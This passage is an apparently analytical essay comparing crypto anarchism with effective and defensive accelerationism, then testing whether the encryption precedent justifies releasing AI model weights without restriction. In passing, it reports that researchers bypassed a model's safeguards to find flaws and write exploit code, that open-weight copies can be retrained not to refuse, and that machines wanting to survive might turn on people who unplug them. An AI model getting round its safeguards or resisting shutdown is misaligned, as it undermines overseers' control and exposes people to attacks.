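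A more recent link is the Alliance for the Future, a Washington lobbying group founded in 2024 to "oppose the escalating panic around AI". That year it campaigned against SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the largest AI models. According to the group's *About Us*, its chairman is the computer scientist Perry Metzger, and Verdon, the founder of e/acc, sits on its board. Metzger wrote often on May's cypherpunks list in the 1990s and later ran the Cryptography Mailing List, where Bitcoin's inventor announced the currency in 2008. The alliance was founded almost two years after the *Notes*, so it cannot explain them. At most it shows that an old cypherpunk thought e/acc was a cause worth joining.

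### Where the two creeds agree and differ

The closest resemblance between the two movements is that their advocates believe the outcome is inevitable but work hard to bring it about. In the 1993 posts, May told the Extropians that government would "ultimately lose" its arms race with cryptography, but also told them to fight the Clipper chip with ridicule, lawsuits and better products. In an interview on the podcast Manifold, Verdon tied progress to the laws of thermodynamics and said that nobody has the power to stop it. Yet he also argued that people who dwell on AI disasters make them more likely. He called this "hyperstition", a word that Land's circle at Warwick invented for ideas that make themselves real. If beliefs can change the outcome that much, it is not inevitable, but claiming that it is helps both men by discouraging opponents and reassuring allies.

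Crypto anarchists and effective accelerationists also both trust markets over planners and assume that regulators mostly serve themselves. Verdon said on Manifold that people who warn about AI give governments a reason to merge with the AI companies, and he wants the two kept apart. He thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power between one company or country and the rest. He favours open-source models as an imperfect way to spread that power, which is the most cypherpunk part of his thinking. Hughes similarly gave away encryption software because he did not trust large organisations to provide privacy.

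But May and Verdon have different goals. May wanted individuals to be able to hide from anyone who might control them, while the *Notes* call for civilisation to capture more energy and become more intelligent, whether or not people remain part of it. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* accuses e/acc of sacrificing human dignity to a technology that it presents as inevitable. May was callous about the poor and about murdered politicians, but he didn't ask people to make way for better minds.

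In July 1994 May agreed with the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of a technological singularity, that it would depend mainly on an AI able to design a better successor. May called this runaway process long awaited and "much-delayed", and compared it to *The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which an American defence computer joins its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world. When a correspondent guessed that it might come in 2050, May replied: "Maybe. But only maybe." He had already told the Extropians that he disliked the word "singularity", because nothing rises to infinity. He expected encryption to cause a "phase change" instead, as when a solid melts, and he thought it would happen much sooner.

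May and Verdon also treat harm differently. May admitted that his system would help murderers and extortionists, but argued that the benefits were greater. Verdon accepts that AI could concentrate power, but in the Manifold interview he treated the fear that it might kill everyone largely as a psychological problem, an inability to live with uncertainty. He gave one substantive reason for calm, saying that current models start up, do a task and shut down, with little or no interest in their own survival. He conceded that this could change, and that machines that wanted to survive might turn on people who threatened to unplug them.

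The two movements have diverged most in their attitudes to the state. May told the Extropians that he was working "toward the overthrow of the present system", and he expected nothing from elections. Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump in 2024 and helped recruit for the new administration, which withdrew Joe Biden's main order on AI safety on its first day. Far fewer people now call themselves e/acc than in 2024, perhaps because the government adopted much of what they wanted.

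### Buterin's version

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, has at least as good a claim to the crypto anarchist inheritance as Verdon, and he claimed it openly in his December 2023 essay *Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again*. A month earlier, Buterin (2023) had answered Andreessen in *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that delay is very harmful, noting that even the world wars are brief dips in a century of rising life expectancy. But he argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right direction. His alternative, defensive accelerationism or d/acc, would speed up technologies that protect people without putting a small elite in charge of them.

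In the 2024 interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin explained the idea with geography. The sea protects an island, so its people can afford to be open and democratic, while on the Mongolian steppe everyone must conquer or be conquered. He thinks technology can make the world more like an island. Encryption does this because encrypting a message takes almost no effort, while breaking the encryption can take enormous resources. By January 2025, Buterin (2025) could list early progress, including open-source vaccines and government identity systems that use zero-knowledge proofs, the technique on which May had relied. May's programme only partly meets this standard, since private messages protect people but anonymous payments for murder help those who attack them, and Hughes's narrower case for privacy meets it far more easily.

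On 25 March 2026 a podcast run by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm, released *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a debate between Buterin and Verdon. They discussed open hardware, whether anyone can slow AI down, and cryptocurrency as a way for people and AI systems to trust each other. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin said he was not against artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) but that it would be safer in eight years than in four. He also complained of an "extremely imbalanced acceleration" in America, where some people build advanced technology while others in the same city are homeless.

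Both men fear that one company or government will end up with far more AI power than everyone else, but they disagree about whether speed makes this more likely. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin gave a mathematical reason to think it does. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, a developer with a 10 per cent lead keeps a 10 per cent lead. But AI that helps to improve itself may grow faster than exponentially. Suppose that each system's growth rate is proportional to its current ability, so that its ability *x* increases at the rate *x*². If one system starts at 1.1 and its rival at 1, then after 0.9 units of time the first has reached 110 and the second only 10, so the leader is eleven times as capable instead of 10 per cent ahead. With such growth, publishing models would keep power spread out only if everyone else could copy the leader's work faster than the leader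 pulled away.

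## Whether the encryption precedent supports unrestricted release of AI models

People who want no legal limits on publishing AI models often point to encryption. The American government tried to control it in the 1990s and gave up, and few people now wish the government had succeeded. The strongest version of their argument has four premises.

1. Anyone can copy software, so nobody can contain it. Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI is the opposite of plutonium, because its raw materials are maths and code.
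2. Publishing software is speech, and the American constitution protects speech. In a post that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, looked for lawsuits that could establish this for creating, distributing and using advanced AI.
3. Spreading a powerful technology stops a few people from dominating everyone else. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, made this case against licensing, and in 2024 Guillaume Verdon called for a "Second Amendment for AI", after the constitutional right to bear arms.
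4. The harms that officials forecast for encryption proved bearable, so people should discount similar forecasts about AI. Corbin Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, calls the alarm about AI the latest in a long line of panics over new communications technologies.

Few of these people would accept the whole argument. Howard wants governments to regulate risky uses of AI, and Ball dismisses the slogan "code is speech" as "copium". Unless control is impossible or unconstitutional, the case for unrestricted release depends on whether spreading AI does more good than harm.

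### Copying

Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. In 1995 MIT Press printed its source code as a book. Export rules issued in 1996 covered encryption code on a floppy disk but generally not on paper, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). In 1997 European volunteers scanned the printed source code of a newer version and put the program online.

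A large AI model is too big to print in practice. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes. At two printed characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page, it would fill about 330 million pages. But people no longer need paper to distribute it, since the same file fits on a pocket-sized drive and a home connection running at 100 megabits a second can download it in about 11 hours.

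Running the model is harder than copying it. The processors need the weights in fast memory. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes and costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the weights alone fill seven of them. Renting is much cheaper. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Hendrix (2026) that GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was too large for home hardware but that many providers would run it for very little money. The hardware is therefore a bigger obstacle to hobbyists than to criminals with some money.

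Training a model from scratch is harder still. Howard put the cost at about $100 million in 2023, but he thought volunteers could get round any limit by pooling their gaming graphics cards. Computers that train a model together have to keep sharing corrections to its weights. For a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, one full set of corrections is 2 terabytes, which would take almost two days to send over the same home connection. Researchers have found ways to compress the corrections and share them less often, so Howard's idea isn't absurd. But a data centre still has an enormous advantage, and governments can find data centres and restrict the sale of chips.

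A government can't recall a model's weights once thousands of people have them, but before then it can control the training and stop a company from publishing. The ease of copying is therefore a poor argument for release, since a decision that nobody can reverse deserves more care beforehand.

A better argument is that somebody else will publish anyway. Moonshot, a Chinese company not bound by American law, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. An American ban would at most preserve that delay, which is useful only if people use the time to prepare.

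### The order of June 2026

The American government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could withdraw a model that stays on its maker's servers. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut both models down for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

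Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein sets out both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, described the bypass as narrow and the flaws as minor. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

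Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts said much the same. On 14 June Stamos and other security leaders published an open letter asking Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the order, according to SC Media. The signatories argued that models like Mythos are good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos added that it was foolish to switch off America's best tools during a race to fix those flaws, with open Chinese models not far behind.

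On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government computing power for joint research and earlier access to future models. According to Fortune, Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

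The encryption controls of the 1990s were public rules covering a whole class of software. They lasted for years, but the software kept spreading despite them because it ran on its users' own machines. The Fable order, a confidential letter to one company, took effect within hours and lasted 18 days. Hosted AI is much easier to control than PGP was, but an order like this would not affect weights that people have already downloaded. GLM 5.2 came out four days after the letter, under a licence that lets anyone use it.

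In both periods, the government also gave foreign customers a reason to avoid American products. Stamos cited advice from Niels Provos, a former Google security engineer, that companies should keep an open-weight model in reserve in case Washington cuts them off again. That is a good reason for some capable open models to exist, but it doesn't require companies to publish every model they make.

The legal basis for the order was weak. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries but applied to foreigners in general. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A foreigner who sends Fable a question gets an answer, not the weights, and the export rules had long treated cloud computing as a service they didn't cover. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers.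 A legal-technology company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later.

### Speech

The main precedent for treating model weights as speech is Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit against the encryption controls. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. Snuffle showed how to turn a hash function, which reduces any data to a short fingerprint, into an encryption system. His point was political as well as scientific, because the rules covered encryption but not hash functions. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish the code, his academic paper or even a set of instructions in English.

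On 6 May 1999, two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code also makes a computer do things, but the judges rejected the idea that code loses First Amendment protection if it has any function at all. Bernstein's program, Snuffle, could not encrypt anything as submitted because he had left out the hash function.

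The judges objected mainly to how the licensing worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Applications they referred to the President could wait indefinitely, and no court could review a refusal. The judges gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs.

The Ninth Circuit's 1999 ruling in Bernstein v. Department of Justice, which treated encryption source code as protected speech, is not binding precedent. The court withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. Other courts have adopted the reasoning, with mixed results for publishers. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld a ban on distributing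 it.

Two years before the Fable order, Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that Bernstein's victory does not carry over to weights. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but even an expert can't tell what a model's billions of weights mean without running the model or analysing it with a computer. Rozenshtein borrows the example of a padlock from another legal scholar, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech.

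Rozenshtein's position has since gained support in court. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about files for 3D-printing guns, the Third Circuit held that purely functional code with no expressive use falls outside the First Amendment. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains the five factors the court set out for deciding which code the amendment covers. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech.

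The best answer to Rozenshtein starts with the rights of the people who use a model. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that AI companies make editorial choices when they pick training data and set guardrails. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) built a similar case on a Supreme Court decision about how social media companies choose what to show. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody can read a model's weights, just as it doesn't matter that nobody reads the grooves of a record.

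Rozenshtein accepts part of this. He agrees that a government could not ban a video game merely because players can't read its machine code. But he wrote in 2024 that most people reach AI models through the cloud and so don't need the weights. The Fable order makes that reply less convincing. It named only foreigners, but American users also lost access overnight, and nobody could have cut off a user who had a copy of the weights.

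Even if weights are speech, some limits on publishing them could survive a court challenge. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who want the law to restrain dangerous AI, think courts probably won't protect weights as such. But they expect courts to treat a ban on releasing open models as a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, which American judges strongly distrust. The Bernstein judges said that licensing can sometimes be lawful if officials decide quickly and a court can promptly review a refusal. They also left open the possibility of restraints where publication would directly and immediately damage national security. A law with a clear standard and those safeguards would have a reasonable chance of surviving. The Fable letter had no published standard or deadline.

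### Power

Howard's case against licensing depends on the difference between having a model and using a service built on it. A company can let the public ask the model questions while its own staff retrain it, study its workings and use it to build the next one. If AI becomes very powerful, he argues, so will the few organisations that hold the full versions, and ambitious people will try to join them, steal from them or take over the board that issues the licences. Publishing the weights would give everyone the same starting point.

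Peter Thiel, an investor in both crypto and AI, said in 2018 that crypto is decentralising and AI is centralising, or, in political terms, that crypto is libertarian and AI is communist. This contrast makes the encryption precedent look less useful. Open weights weaken the contrast but don't remove it. If you encrypt a message properly, a company with a thousand times as many computers as you still can't read it. But if you and that company download the same AI model, the company can run a thousand times as many copies. You also can't get the next model unless someone who can afford to train it decides to publish it.

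Meredith Whittaker (2024), in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, doubts that the encryption campaigners of the 1990s spread power very far. She runs the encrypted messaging app Signal and does not favor government controls. In her account, the campaigners defeated the government but did not restrain companies. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a plan for internet commerce that endorsed advertising as a source of income and set no limits on companies tracking their customers. Two years later it lifted most restrictions on encryption.

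Companies quickly encrypted card payments because they needed to sell things, but the large email providers never made PGP a standard part of their service. The government could then turn to the companies for data, some of which it could not legally have collected itself. The data that Google, Meta and others had stored, and the computers they had bought to process it, later gave them a lead in AI.

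Whittaker's history does not establish that freeing encryption caused the outcome she describes, since Congress could have freed encryption and also passed a strict privacy law. She admits she has no hard proof that officials gave up the controls because they expected to get the data from companies, and she does not want the controls back. But her account weakens the claim that publishing a technology is enough to spread power. Even if anyone can download an open-weight model, the same few companies will still own most of the chips, data centres and customer records.

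### Harm

In the 1990s a State Department official warned in the Bernstein case that encryption would help terrorists, drug smugglers and other people hostile to American interests. Encryption has helped criminals, but the world has coped, partly because the police found other ways to catch them, such as hacking phones and tracing money. That is some evidence against trusting officials' forecasts. How far it applies to AI depends on whether AI and encryption do harm in the same way.

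Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a burglar's plans, but it doesn't help him break in. A capable AI model, by contrast, can find a flaw in a hospital's software and write the code to exploit it. The distinction isn't perfect, since ransomware gangs attack with encryption and security teams use AI to repair their own systems. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in December 2026 suggest that a model may even undo the protection that encryption gives.

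Howard would secure the things that AI could be used to attack rather than restrict the models. He reasons that if AI can find a weak point, defenders can use it to find that point first, and that most people want to defend. But finding a weak point doesn't fix it. He also argues that only using a model can do harm, not developing it, but developers use a model throughout testing. In one of his examples, criminals might use machines that print DNA to make a dangerous germ. He concedes that securing all of these machines would be "a big job", though smaller than policing every computer.

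For software, much depends on whether programs contain a limited number of serious flaws, a question Stamos raised but could not answer. If they do, defenders can eventually find and fix them all, and publishing capable models will have made software safer after a dangerous period. If each better model keeps finding new flaws, every release gives attackers more flaws to exploit. Stamos thinks that in 2025 AI models became better than almost any human at finding flaws, and far cheaper. Someone who knows a little about security can now use them to find several flaws in an obscure program and write working code to exploit one. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* says defenders have a limited time to get ahead and predicts that attacks using AI will become far more common within months.

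Publishing a model's weights also rules out adding a filter later, which is how the Fable dispute ended. Anthropic could add one because every request passes through systems it controls. A company that has published its weights can't add a filter to copies that other people run, and those people can retrain the model not to refuse requests.

A publisher can still make a model less dangerous before releasing it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above the previous version's 33 per cent. Even if the world coped well with the earlier model, that is little evidence that it would cope with one so much more capable.
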